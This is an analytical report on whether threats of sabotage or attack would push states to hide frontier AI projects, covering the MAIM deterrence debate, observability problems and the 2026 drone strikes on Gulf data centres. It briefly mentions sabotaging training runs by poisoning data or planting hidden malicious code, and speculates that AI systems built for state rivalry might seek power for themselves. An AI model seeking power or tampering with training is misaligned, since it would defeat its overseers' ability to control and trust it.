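# Secret AI development under threat of preventive attack, and its effects on safety and cooperation

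## How fear of attack could lead a state to hide its AI work

A state might hide its most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) project if it expects a rival to sabotage or bomb it. Hiding might keep the project intact, but it might also leave the builders with nobody outside to check their work. Other governments might have to guess how far the work has come, which matters a good deal if they are trying to negotiate limits on it.

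There is no public evidence so far that a state has hidden AI work for fear of attack. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, see nothing yet like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. The threat of attack is less hypothetical, since strikes hit data centres in the Gulf in 2026. Most of the evidence on how threatened states behave comes from older nuclear and biological weapons programmes, and it applies only partly to AI.

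### Why a rival might attack

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most cognitive tasks about as well as capable humans. Superintelligence means AI that is far better than humans at nearly all of them. Some strategists believe that a state that reached superintelligence well before its rivals could overpower them, perhaps even by disabling their nuclear weapons. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a rival that shared this belief would see the leading project as a threat to its survival and might accept some risk of war to stop it.

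Experts disagree about whether AI could confer that kind of power, but believing that it could is enough to motivate an attack. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) argue that adversaries of the United States might act on a fear of American dominance even if such dominance is technically impossible. States can also fear what private companies are able to do. Patell and Guest cite research on Chinese military writers who reacted to AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, by treating the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

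A preventive strike is an attack meant to stop a rival from gaining a dangerous capability later, while a preemptive strike hits a rival that seems about to attack. (Usage varies. Katzke and Futerman write "preemptive" for attacks on data centres before a superintelligence exists, which are preventive in the sense used here.) Preemption happens on short warning, but a preventive attacker can wait and choose when to strike, and the target can use those months or years to hide its work by moving facilities underground or dispersing them.

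A preventive attack could be carried out without explosives. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), under which states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them. It describes a series of escalating options, starting with espionage. The next is covert sabotage, in which a coerced insider tampers with training data, or hackers quietly degrade the training process so that the finished system performs poorly. After that come open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants, then physical attacks on data centres, then wider hostilities. Katzke and Futerman extend the range to tactical nuclear weapons.

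Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, judge the probability of preventive war over AGI to be low in absolute terms. They think a state is more likely to fight to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. If so, the state catching up would have the most reason to hide its work. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a researcher at the American think tank RAND argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. These arguments concern war and apply much less to sabotage, such as hacking a cooling system. A government deciding whether to hide its project would also act on its own estimate of the danger, which could be far higher than an outside analyst's.

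### What an attacker could hit, and what a state could hide

Frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems at a given time, currently depends on very large data centres full of specialised chips, which need electricity and cooling on an industrial scale. A large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan, so the supply is also vulnerable. Frontier AI development also relies on a fairly small number of experts, whom a rival could recruit, blackmail or kill.

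Much of a state's AI work is hard to conceal. Katzke and Futerman point to construction visible to satellites, energy use, supply chains, and the movements of researchers, and conclude that a state probably could not keep a superintelligence project secret. Building underground would be of limited help. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that burying a giant data centre would make construction take three to five times as long as normal and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Cooling it would be a serious engineering problem, and adding ten times as many chips later would be close to impossible. Insiders and hackers could still gain access to it.

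Algorithms and model weights, the numbers that store what a trained system has learned, are easier to hide than data centres because a developer can copy and move them without building anything. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that improvements in algorithms do not depend on big clusters of machines in known places. They expect that better algorithms, better chips and training spread across many sites will eventually let developers pass today's frontier without giant data centres. Katzke and Futerman concede in a footnote that such changes would make control harder, so concealment will probably get easier over time.

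A state can also hide the work done inside a visible data centre, because a satellite photograph does not show whether the machines are training a new frontier model or answering customers' questions. A hidden programme is therefore best defined broadly, as a project whose existence, location or progress a state deliberately conceals from rivals and outside inspectors. For AI in the near term, progress looks like the easiest of these to hide and existence the hardest. Observability means how well one state can tell what another's programme is doing and how far it has come.

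### From threat to secrecy to mistrust

The worry about hidden AI programmes rests on a chain of four steps, and some links are stronger than others.

The threat of attack plausibly gives a state a reason to hide its AI work, but hiding is only one possible response. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, the RAND analyst Karl Mueller sorts the ways of averting an attack into making it look unlikely to succeed, threatening retaliation, and offering reassurance. Hiding facilities, like fortifying them, falls in the first group. Transparency is a form of reassurance, so a threatened state could instead open up, an option Patell and Guest develop at length. It could also make its AI industry better able to survive damage, which is part of what Frelinger and Mueller recommend in *The AGI Rideout Strategy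 for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026). Or it could hold back. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) raises the possibility that the threat of sabotage alone leads countries to police themselves and avoid provocative development.

Concealment in turn harms technical safety, the methods for making an AI system do what its developers intend and for detecting when it does not. A hidden project cannot easily invite outsiders to test its systems. If its researchers discover a dangerous flaw that other developers' systems probably share, they may be unable to warn anyone without revealing what they have built. Outsiders who find such a flaw could also fail to warn the project if they do not know what it is working on.

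Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a race encourages secrecy, because developers want to stop competitors from copying their ideas, and that this conflicts with the openness public debate needs. They also argue that racing undermines safety research, for two reasons that don't depend on secrecy. First, if a race doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to use each generation of AI for safety work before a stronger one replaces it. Second, many safety methods, such as tests for dangerous capabilities or audits for unintended objectives, only warn of a problem, and a warning is of little use to a developer who can't risk pausing. A state that hid its work without hurrying would avoid both problems, but a state hiding from attack has some reason to hurry, because the longer the work takes, the more time the enemy has to find the site.

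Secrecy may also make rivals more fearful, because they can see less of what a state is doing. Sarah Kreps, in the same volume as Mueller's chapter, argues that the main danger is a long period of ambiguity before AGI, when states misjudge each other's capabilities and intentions. AI is hard to measure even when it isn't hidden because, as Rendall and colleagues observe, it cannot be counted like missiles. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a scenario in which a state has started hiding its frontier work, which leads its opponent to believe, mistakenly, that a particular data centre is training the most advanced system in existence. The opponent then considers firing missiles at it. In that case, hiding the work would have shifted the danger to another building without reducing it.

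The final effect in this chain is the loss of a cooperative solution, an agreement between rivals to limit, slow or jointly check dangerous development. Such agreements usually need verification, which lets each party confirm that the others are keeping their word. Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss a voluntary halt to AI development because each side would fear the other's secret work and carry on.

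In a simple game, it is possible to calculate how much doubt an agreement can survive. Katzke and Futerman model the choice as a trust dilemma, in which each state likes mutual restraint best but would rather race than be the only one holding back. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and a mutual race is worth 1. A state that races alone gets 2, and the other gets 0. If *p* is the probability that the other side is holding back, restraint is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*). Restraint is the better choice whenever *p* is above one in nine, so a state can strongly suspect the other of racing and still do better on average by holding back.

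Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use different numbers: 3 for mutual restraint, 3 for racing alone, 1 for a race and 0 for being left behind. If *p* is the probability that the other side holds back, restraint is worth 3*p* and racing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*). Racing is worth more for any *p* below 1, so even the slightest suspicion of a hidden project would be enough to break the agreement. Neither set of figures is a measurement, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask readers to look only at the ordering. But comparing the results from the two sets suggests that secrecy does most damage to an agreement when racing alone looks nearly as attractive as mutual restraint, and much less when both sides think a race would be a disaster even for the winner.

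Arms control monitoring has to reveal enough to prove compliance without revealing so much that it endangers the state under inspection. Katzke and Futerman, following the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, call this a transparency-security tradeoff. Fear of attack complicates it further, because a state that honestly declares where its AI facilities are also gives a potential attacker a list of targets.

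### What secrecy might be good for

The case for secrecy is stronger than the argument above suggests, and much of it concerns theft. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote in 2025 that AI companies could not stop a capable foreign state from stealing their models. They rated the companies' security at two to three on a five-level scale, where level five can withstand the best-resourced state attackers. A thief who copies a model's weights gets its capabilities but not necessarily the developer's caution, so some secrecy is itself a safety measure.

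Protection against theft also preserves a lead, which could give a developer more time. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a country comfortably ahead could give up part of its lead to make its systems safe. Rendall and colleagues object that this assumes China would not attack first and Washington would use the time for safety. The objection seems right, but a developer two years ahead of its rival can still pause for six months more easily than one two weeks ahead.

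Good security may make an attack more tempting. Katzke and Futerman describe a dilemma for the United States, in which weak security would let rivals keep pace by stealing American research, while strong security may lead them to use force instead. They add that extreme security measures could put off talented researchers, and that gathering everything in one guarded place would make it easier to destroy in a single strike.

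Secrecy might also make a race less intense, because a state that does not know it is behind has less reason to speed up. Researchers have used mathematical models of AI races to test when this holds. The effect would end if the secret came out, and the discovery could cause more alarm than an open programme would have.

Finally, a threat might lead rivals to negotiate. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the ability to sabotage a project gives a state leverage to demand inspections, and that a state which wants the benefits of better AI can lower its risk of sabotage by accepting them. Openness protects the inspected state if inspectors would find something harmless, but it hastens an attack if they would find what the rival fears, unless the inspected state is willing to give up the project or accept limits on it.

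### Secrecy towards rivals, the public and colleagues

A secret programme can be closed to some people and open to others, and the damage secrecy does depends on who is kept out.

Secrecy towards rivals mainly affects the risk of war and the chance of an agreement. A project hidden from rivals can still do good safety work if it has enough capable people and lets independent experts at home examine its systems.

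Secrecy towards the public removes a different check, because citizens and legislators cannot object to risks they have not heard of. Katzke and Futerman worry that a superintelligence project run in secret would escape democratic control altogether. Secrecy can also shut out academic and independent safety researchers. A milder form already exists with unreleased AI models, which developers have built and may use internally but have not offered to the public.

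Compartmentalisation, or secrecy among colleagues, means giving each worker only the information needed for their own task. This limits what a spy or a disgruntled employee can take. Of the three forms of secrecy, it probably poses the most direct threat to technical safety, because some faults are visible only to a person who can compare two parts of a system. Fear of covert sabotage would encourage compartmentalisation. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs are unpredictable even without interference, which makes sabotage hard to distinguish from ordinary bugs. A project under threat might therefore mistake bugs for sabotage and restrict access further.

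The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, hid its purpose from most of its own workers and nearly the whole American public, but Soviet spies obtained key information from it.

### Four questions for every case

One can compare an AI company with a uranium plant by asking what the rival threatened, whether the target believed it, what the target hid and from whom, and whether the hiding started before or after the threat. The order matters because weapons programmes tend to be secret anyway, for fear of copying or to achieve surprise, so secrecy in a threatened programme does not by itself show that the threat caused it.

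One question is what happened to safety. In a nuclear or biological programme, this means accidents, exposures and ignored warnings, which are only rough stand-ins for an AI system behaving in ways its developers did not intend. The other question is what happened to cooperation, which could mean inspections, a treaty or just a rival's willingness to keep talking.

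## The 2025 proposal to deter AI projects by threatening sabotage

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. Its best-known idea is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which rivals deter each other's AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. Critics at several American research organisations responded within weeks. Among other objections, some doubted that anyone would carry out the threat, but most pointed to the difficulty of knowing what a rival is building.

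### How the deterrent is meant to work

The argument takes the perspective of a state that is falling behind. If its rival builds a superintelligence and loses control of it, the disaster will spread beyond the rival's borders. If the rival keeps control, it can dominate everyone else. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that the lagging state has reason to stop the project in either case, whatever the builders intend. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) give the example of Russia, which would not be reassured by American promises to use a superintelligence peacefully.

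The proposal is mainly meant to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely on their own and each generation designs the next. This could turn a small lead into an enormous one, with very little human supervision. Ordinary AI work is not supposed to provoke an attack. Hendrycks has described thousands of AIs doing fully automated research as an example of a red line, and he expects a recursion to take months and to be noticeable from outside.

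Rivals would respond in steps, from espionage up to wider hostilities. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to frontier development, argues that escalating gradually gives the target a chance to back down. He says it also lets an attacker find out whether a mild measure works before trying a harsher one.

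Hendrycks and colleagues think a crude version of this standoff will arise whether or not anyone plans it, and they propose measures to make it less dangerous. States would tell each other which projects they consider intolerable. They would build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill few people, and help rivals distinguish a destabilising project from one that runs consumer chatbots. Inspections, perhaps partly carried out by AI, would supplement spying. Hendrycks and Khoja add that states should avoid protecting their projects so heavily that rivals see it as a drastic escalation.

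Several of these measures would require a government to leave its most valuable project easy to see and damage. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, found it unclear whether the proposal was a forecast or a recommendation. Hendrycks and colleagues present it as both. A government that accepts the recommendation might agree to keep its project visible, but the forecast has to hold for governments that have made no such agreement, and those are the governments with a reason to hide theirs.

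### Prevention instead of retaliation

The name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) echoes Mutual Assured Destruction, the Cold War condition in which the United States and the Soviet Union could each absorb a nuclear attack and still destroy the attacker, so neither would gain by striking first. Under MAIM, a state threatens to sabotage a rival's AI project without waiting to be attacked.

Deterrence theorists call this denial, which means making an action likely to fail. They distinguish it from punishment, which harms the actor even if the action succeeds. Abecassis notes that denial tends to be more stable than punishment when it is credible, but that it loses its effect if the deterrer can't come close to guaranteeing failure. Attacks on assets unconnected with AI, at the top of the MAIM ladder, are punishment.

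The switch to prevention makes concealment destabilizing. Missile submarines help keep a nuclear standoff stable because nobody can find them, which makes a disarming first strike hopeless. MAIM instead requires exposure, and Hendrycks and Khoja write that it keeps rival projects "visible and vulnerable to each other". Michael Mazarr of RAND objects in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that this reverses Cold War logic, since the nuclear peace rested on neither side being able to strike first successfully. A state that applied Cold War logic to its AI projects would start hiding them.

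Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence work. A nuclear attack is an unmistakable provocation, the victim can see it coming, and the victim knows who launched it. Enough of the victim's weapons will survive to retaliate, and the retaliation will get through. States keep control of their weapons, and everyone understands all of this in advance. They judge that MAIM lacks four of these features (clear provocation, visibility, attribution and shared understanding) and that the other three are doubtful.

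Hendrycks and Khoja reply that they meant the nuclear parallel as a teaching device and that sabotage requires neither retaliation nor attribution. They seem right about attribution, because a ruined training run stays ruined even if nobody learns who ruined it. But their reply doesn't solve the problem of visibility. A government that retaliates for a nuclear attack only has to notice the attack, whereas one that wants to prevent a superintelligence has to judge how far along a software project is.

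Hendrycks and Khoja prefer to compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear development. But China and the United States, unlike Iran, could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 American nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so a Chinese attempt to sabotage an American AI project could risk nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja cite much the same threat as evidence that vague red lines can deter, since nobody has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid. But if the threat deters attacks on the grid, it might also deter the attacks on data centres that MAIM relies on.

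Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either power going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They make an exception for a rival whose leading AIs are evidently undergoing an intelligence explosion, a runaway process of AI improving AI. A government planning such an explosion would therefore gain most from hiding that it was under way, and could leave its AI facilities in plain view.

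### What a rival could see

*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), an essay by Jason Ross Arnold, is the fullest treatment of the visibility problem. It appeared in AI Frontiers, an online magazine that Hendrycks edits. Arnold divides the problem into four parts.

Arnold's first concern is that rivals will watch the wrong things. Chips, computing power and data centres are relatively easy to count, but progress also comes from new algorithms and model designs and from more efficient use of data. His example is DeepSeek-R1, a model that a Chinese company released in January 2025 after spending far less than American developers had spent on comparable systems. Senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. DeepSeek published the model for anyone to download, and a company trying to hide its progress could presumably have caused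 a greater surprise.

Another difficulty is that MAIM assumes a rival will have time to notice a dangerous project, decide what to do about it and act. After a sudden breakthrough, that time could run out before an intelligence agency understood what was happening. Arnold also expects development to be spread over many laboratories, some with several sites each, and he counts at least a dozen American companies working on frontier models. His last concern is that surveillance is itself provocative, because a spy close enough to measure a project's progress could also steal its methods, and the other side can't easily tell which the spy came to do.

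These difficulties can lead a state to attack a harmless project (a false positive) or miss a dangerous one (a false negative). Arnold imagines the United States ordering sabotage after seeing China stockpile advanced chips, when China was only preparing a national cloud computing service. He also imagines American agencies noticing a powerful new model design too late. A government with ambiguous evidence can wait or attack, and the project may be dangerous or harmless, so there are four possible outcomes.

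| | The rival is close to superintelligence | The rival is not close |
|---|---|---|
| **Wait** | False negative: the rival gets there first and may become dominant | No attack takes place, but the doubt remains |
| **Attack** | The attack may stop or delay the project, with a risk of retaliation | False positive: an unnecessary attack, followed perhaps by retaliation and escalation |

Fear of domination makes a government more willing to attack. As an invented example, suppose a government thinks domination would be twenty times as bad as the conflict an attack might start. If the attack is sure to work, it looks worthwhile once the chance that the rival is close to domination exceeds 5%. If the attack has a 50% chance of working, the threshold rises to 10%. A government with a great deal at stake might therefore attack without waiting for good evidence.

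They also distinguish hiding a project's location from hiding its progress. Hiding the location makes an attack less likely to work, so a rival needs a stronger suspicion before attacking. If a state hides only the project's progress, the rival still knows where to strike but has to guess how advanced the project is. This protects the project less, and only if the rival comes to believe that there is little to worry about. Frontier projects can currently hide their progress much more easily than their location.

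Arnold expects states to try to hide their AI progress. If superintelligence brings dominance and a rival may attack to prevent it, each side has strong reasons for extreme secrecy and aggressive counterespionage. Either might also spread false information that understates its progress. In his example, China misleads the United States, perhaps using advanced AI to help design the campaign. He calls this rational for China even though it would destabilise deterrence, particularly if the United States found out.

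It is unclear whether a state could keep such a secret. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, by Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, reviews the arguments on both sides (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). Delaney thinks American security is probably too weak to stop China from following technical developments inside American projects, and that even an intelligence explosion would probably last long enough for China to notice. China might still misread what it saw, because influential people there are more sceptical than their American counterparts that language models will lead to superintelligence, and because it is far harder to predict what an unprecedented technology will do than to spy on its development.

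Arnold agrees that American laboratories are easy to penetrate. He thinks Chinese ones are much harder, because the state can watch its own people more closely and the leading companies have close ties to the government, although many Chinese companies publish their models. If both analysts are right, China could hide a programme more easily than the United States could, and the American government would be more likely to have to guess what its rival was doing.

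Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs raise the odds of conflict, but they deny that this counts against MAIM, because the same dangers would exist in any race to superintelligence. That is a fair answer to the charge that MAIM creates the fear, but a weaker one to Arnold's point about incentives. A race already gives developers a reason to guard ideas that competitors could copy. An explicit threat to sabotage an activity also gives them a reason to conceal that it is happening, even from a rival with no use for the ideas.

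### Bunkers and scattered machines

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a state cannot easily hide frontier data centres underground because they are so large and give off so much heat. Defending them in the near term would take a great deal of time and effort and make the state much less competitive, so a state that chose to build underground could fall behind before construction was finished.

This is a strong argument about bunkers, and Wildeford and Delaney suggest only that a sufficiently motivated military project might build underground anyway. They put more weight on distributed computing, in which developers spread the training of one model over many ordinary sites. A developer that can do this doesn't need a bunker, because its machines could sit in buildings that look like any other data centre.

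Delaney notes that frontier computing remains very centralised, and that a state that stopped to protect or disperse its projects would give its rival time to catch up. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect better chips and algorithms to make any MAIM regime temporary. Hendrycks and colleagues foresee a time when frontier development needs less computing power or can be less concentrated, and they hope that AI-assisted verification will then help. Arnold replies that the tools for this do not exist and might arrive too late to matter. An unsigned comment defending MAIM, posted below Wildeford and Delaney's article, proposes that states could agree to keep their computing centralised after the technology no longer requires it. That might work, but centralisation would then depend on a promise that a state could break in secret, rather than on a technical limit.

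Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that a government that hardens its project and refuses to negotiate, even after the first acts of sabotage, confirms its hostile intentions, and that its rivals could then justify stronger measures. This gives governments a reason to avoid conspicuous bunkers, but less reason to avoid quietly dispersing their projects, since rivals can penalise only the protection they notice.

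If concealment succeeded, it could push an attacker towards cruder weapons. The harshest option on Delaney's list is a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere, whose electromagnetic pulse could damage electronics and the power grid across the continental United States and set AI back by years. An attacker would not need to know where the data centres were. The pulse would also do enormous damage to everything else that runs on electricity, so the threat is hard to believe, but concealment would have removed some of the milder alternatives.

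### Whether the threat would stop a determined state

In the earliest of these critiques, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) question whether a credible threat would deter anyone, because a state loses about as much by halting its project as by having it destroyed in an attack. The state might as well carry on and hope that no attack comes.

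A little algebra shows what else a deterrent would need. Let *V* be the value to a state of finishing its project, *q* the chance that a rival finds and stops it, and *c* any further cost of being caught, such as damage from a wider conflict. Halting is worth 0. Carrying on is worth (1 − *q*)*V* − *qc*. If *c* is zero, carrying on is better for any *q* below 1, which is the RAND objection. If the rival is 90% sure to stop the project, *c* has to be at least one ninth of *V* to deter the state. If the state hides well enough to bring that chance down to 50%, *c* has to equal the whole of *V*. Moderately good concealment would thus multiply the necessary punishment by nine. (The calculation leaves out anything the state would gain if its rival also held back, which would make halting more attractive.)

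Abecassis doubts that saboteurs could get close to 90%. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training and can return to an earlier saved version if something goes wrong. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of the machines it could have reached. AI hardware varies more and belongs to many organisations, and its owners can switch it off when they detect an attack.

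Abecassis also draws on tabletop exercises, in which people play governments and companies. In two exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's projects in secret. Both sides kept developing AI, somewhat more slowly, and Abecassis had never seen espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes stop development. He admits that the sample is limited. Players also risk nothing by carrying on, so the exercises may make governments look bolder than they would be.

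Delaney is less dismissive of the threat, and estimates a roughly 70% chance that China expects American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If it does, there is about a 60% chance that China attacks effectively enough to delay the United States by six months or more, and then another 60% chance that Washington backs down. The chance of all three is roughly 25%. These are one analyst's judgements, and Delaney notes that the steps influence one another, since China is less likely to attack if it expects a fierce response. Delaney adds that if the United States expected to be attacked and then give in, its best option might be to "not (visibly) race", which leaves open the possibility of a hidden programme.

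In their reply, Hendrycks and Khoja defend a weaker claim, that MAIM can be useful without preventing superintelligence. They say that a threat tied to especially dangerous methods should steer a rival towards safer ones, and that protecting a project uses up money that would otherwise go into research. Both effects are plausible, but the threat can steer a developer towards safer methods only if outsiders can tell which methods the developer is using. If they can't, the developer may find it easier to hide a dangerous method, such as recursion, than to give it up.

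Mazarr also objects that a state that reaches superintelligence before it is attacked might be able to prevent the attack. If so, a hidden programme only has to stay hidden until the work is finished, and a government counting on this would rush the work as well as hide it.

### Red lines and inspections

Deterrence needs a threshold that the other side can recognise. Abecassis argues that a recursion is a poor threshold, partly because it comes so late that a rival would have little time to act, and partly because developers can approach it in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. Hendrycks and Khoja reply to the first point that a recursion would take months to years in most projections. On the second, they argue that ambiguity can deter, as it does in other areas of defence, and that states can clarify their limits through talks or small early acts of sabotage.

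Ambiguity may well deter a cautious government, but the argument about small steps has held up better since then. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues wrote that the early stages of AI speeding up its own development were arguably visible, because coding agents now do so much AI engineering. Mazarr saw no sign that either the US or the Chinese government thought a decisive moment was near. If each increase in automation passes without a response, a government that wanted to fully automate AI development would need to hide only the last stages.

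Inspections would help settle such questions, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to lead to them. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state can't threaten a rival over a red line unless it can see whether the rival has crossed it. If it needs inspections to see that, it can't use the threat to obtain them. The state could instead threaten assets it can already see, including ones unrelated to dangerous AI, but Abecassis describes that as close to blackmail and doubts that anyone has tried it before.

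Hendrycks and Khoja answer in part that deterrence can start from what each state can do alone and grow into verification later. Ordinary espionage could supply enough knowledge to make the first threats credible, as long as the laboratories remain easy to penetrate. But the threat of sabotage gives those laboratories a reason to improve their security. Delaney therefore advises anyone who favours MAIM not to aim for the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see more and use cyberattacks instead of missiles.

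This is hard to reconcile with another part of the strategy, which calls for states to keep dangerous AI capabilities away from terrorists and other malicious users. A laboratory would have to be secure against criminals yet remain open to a foreign intelligence service. Formal inspections might make both possible, because the inspected state decides who enters and what they may look at, but deliberately weak security almost certainly would not.

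Abecassis proposes moving the red line back to activities that are harder to conceal, such as making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in one place. Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge that the same inspections could support such earlier limits. However, earlier limits would also delay much useful AI, and a state may be less willing to fight over a chip factory than over a superintelligence.

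MAIM's main attraction for technical safety is that, if it forces both sides to go slowly, researchers have longer to work out how to control advanced systems. Delaney treats this extra time as the chief benefit of the version that succeeds. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that a long period of deterrence could also do harm. To compete under such a regime, a state would want AI systems that strongly favour its own side and help to police its rivals, and such systems might be more likely to seek power for themselves, though this is speculative.

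Sabotage could affect safety more directly. Delaney notes that China might insert hidden malicious code into American training runs, or merely claim to have done so, and that the Americans might then not trust their own models with sensitive work. This distrust might make them more careful about using AI in weapons, but would also make it even harder for safety researchers to tell sabotage from ordinary bugs.

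### An alternative built on resilience

Mazarr proposes replacing the threat with what he calls Resilient Equilibrium, in which the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress. Washington would also gather as much intelligence as possible about Chinese and other programmes, invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind, and make American society harder to damage by AI-enabled attacks of any kind. Frelinger and Mueller's 2026 plan is similar, and aims neither to win the race nor to slow it.

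Mazarr bases his plan on the expectation that superintelligence will arrive through many small advances, at different times in different fields. No single advance would then justify a war, and no state would suddenly find itself at a rival's mercy. He also expects the benefits to take years to reach militaries and industry.

Near the end of the essay, he approvingly quotes a summary he had ChatGPT write, in which threats and brinkmanship encourage secrecy and arms racing. Yet his own list of ways to protect the American AI industry includes "hiding, concealing and dispersing" parts of it. This is defensible because an enemy has less reason to attack a target it can't find, such as a submarine. The promise not to attack is meant to restore the reassurance that hiding takes away.

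If both countries followed Mazarr's plan, each would try to learn as much as possible about the other's projects while concealing parts of its own. From abroad, an AI site dispersed for protection might look very much like one dispersed to conceal a recursion. Either government could easily promise not to attack and later withdraw the promise. Hendrycks and Khoja's warning that an opaque and heavily protected race would invite panic therefore applies to Mazarr's plan as well, though with less force if progress is as gradual as he expects. Their own estimate that a recursion would take months to years partly overlaps with his view. A rival that missed the first six months of a recursion lasting several years would probably still have time to respond, but it might not learn of a three-month recursion until it was over.

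## Data centres as military targets in 2026

Arguments about attacking data centres were mostly hypothetical until March 2026, when Iranian drones damaged three Amazon sites in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Bahrain. Balents (2026), in *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn't Ready*, calls the strikes the first deliberate physical attack on private data centres in military history. Iran was retaliating in a war, not trying to stop AI development, so the strikes are weak evidence that a state would attack to prevent a superintelligence. They are better evidence of how much damage a few drones can do and how owners respond when a site is damaged or threatened.

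### Six months offline

Iran sent swarms of drones at American-owned data centres the day after the United States and Israel began bombing it, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*. Amazon's cloud computing division, Amazon Web Services, at first said only that "objects" had caused sparks and a fire at one site in the UAE. A day later it acknowledged that drones had "directly struck" two of its data centres there, and that another had landed close enough to a site in Bahrain to damage it. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and the water used to put out the fires did further damage.

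Amazon groups its data centres into regions, each with at least three physically separate "availability zones" no more than 100 kilometres apart. If a fire or power cut disables one zone, the others take over. w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes amidst war* quotes Amazon as saying that two of the three UAE zones were significantly impaired. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that losing two zones at once defeated the usual backup plans, which are designed for a local accident. Some services failed even in the undamaged zone because they depended on the other two.

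AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) called the disruption localised and limited, which was true compared with software faults that have taken Amazon services down worldwide. But it was serious in the Gulf, where banking apps and corporate systems stopped working. Amazon helped customers move their data to Europe, the United States and elsewhere, and the UAE let some organisations send data abroad despite strict rules on keeping it in the country.

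Amazon warned from the start that recovery would take a long time, as Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported on 3 March. On 30 April Amazon confirmed that neither region could yet support customers' applications, and Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* (2026) estimated that full recovery would take nearly half a year. But in September, more than six months after the attack, the Journal counted over 130 services still disrupted in Abu Dhabi and 140 in Bahrain, and only five restored in each.

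By then Iran had attacked the Bahrain site again. On 21 July the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the most powerful branch of Iran's armed forces, said it had destroyed Amazon's infrastructure there with several cruise missiles. Altawell (2026), who reported the claim in *Iran’s IRGC claims missile strike on Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain*, could not verify it. CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026) counted at least five data centres that the two sides had attacked by early August, including one in Iran that the United States hit in response.

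### Iran's reasons

Iran has given wartime reasons for its attacks on data centres. The Guard Corps said the July strike was retaliation for American air raids on the Darkhovin nuclear power plant, according to AzerNEWS's *Iran says it struck Amazon data center infrastructure in Bahrain*. It also accused Amazon of providing cloud services to American military intelligence. Amazon is one of four companies that share a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract, so Iran could plausibly argue that it was hitting a military supplier. Early in the war the Guard Corps had published a list of 29 technology targets in the region, including sites belonging to Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir.

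CNN also reports an economic motive. Iran had been bombarding its neighbours' refineries and tourist attractions to make the war expensive for them, and data centres fit the same strategy because a cheap drone can wreck very costly equipment. None of these motives depends on what an AI system might do in the future. The sites Iran hit were ordinary cloud facilities, which the Journal says tend to be much smaller than AI data centres.

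In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE, a $30 billion AI cluster under construction in Abu Dhabi, as a possible target. The video included a map that purportedly showed the site, with the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and Cisco are helping to build the complex, which is close to an air base that hosts American troops, so Iran had the same reasons to threaten it as to attack Amazon. Whatever the motive, a strike there would have delayed a good deal of AI computing capacity.

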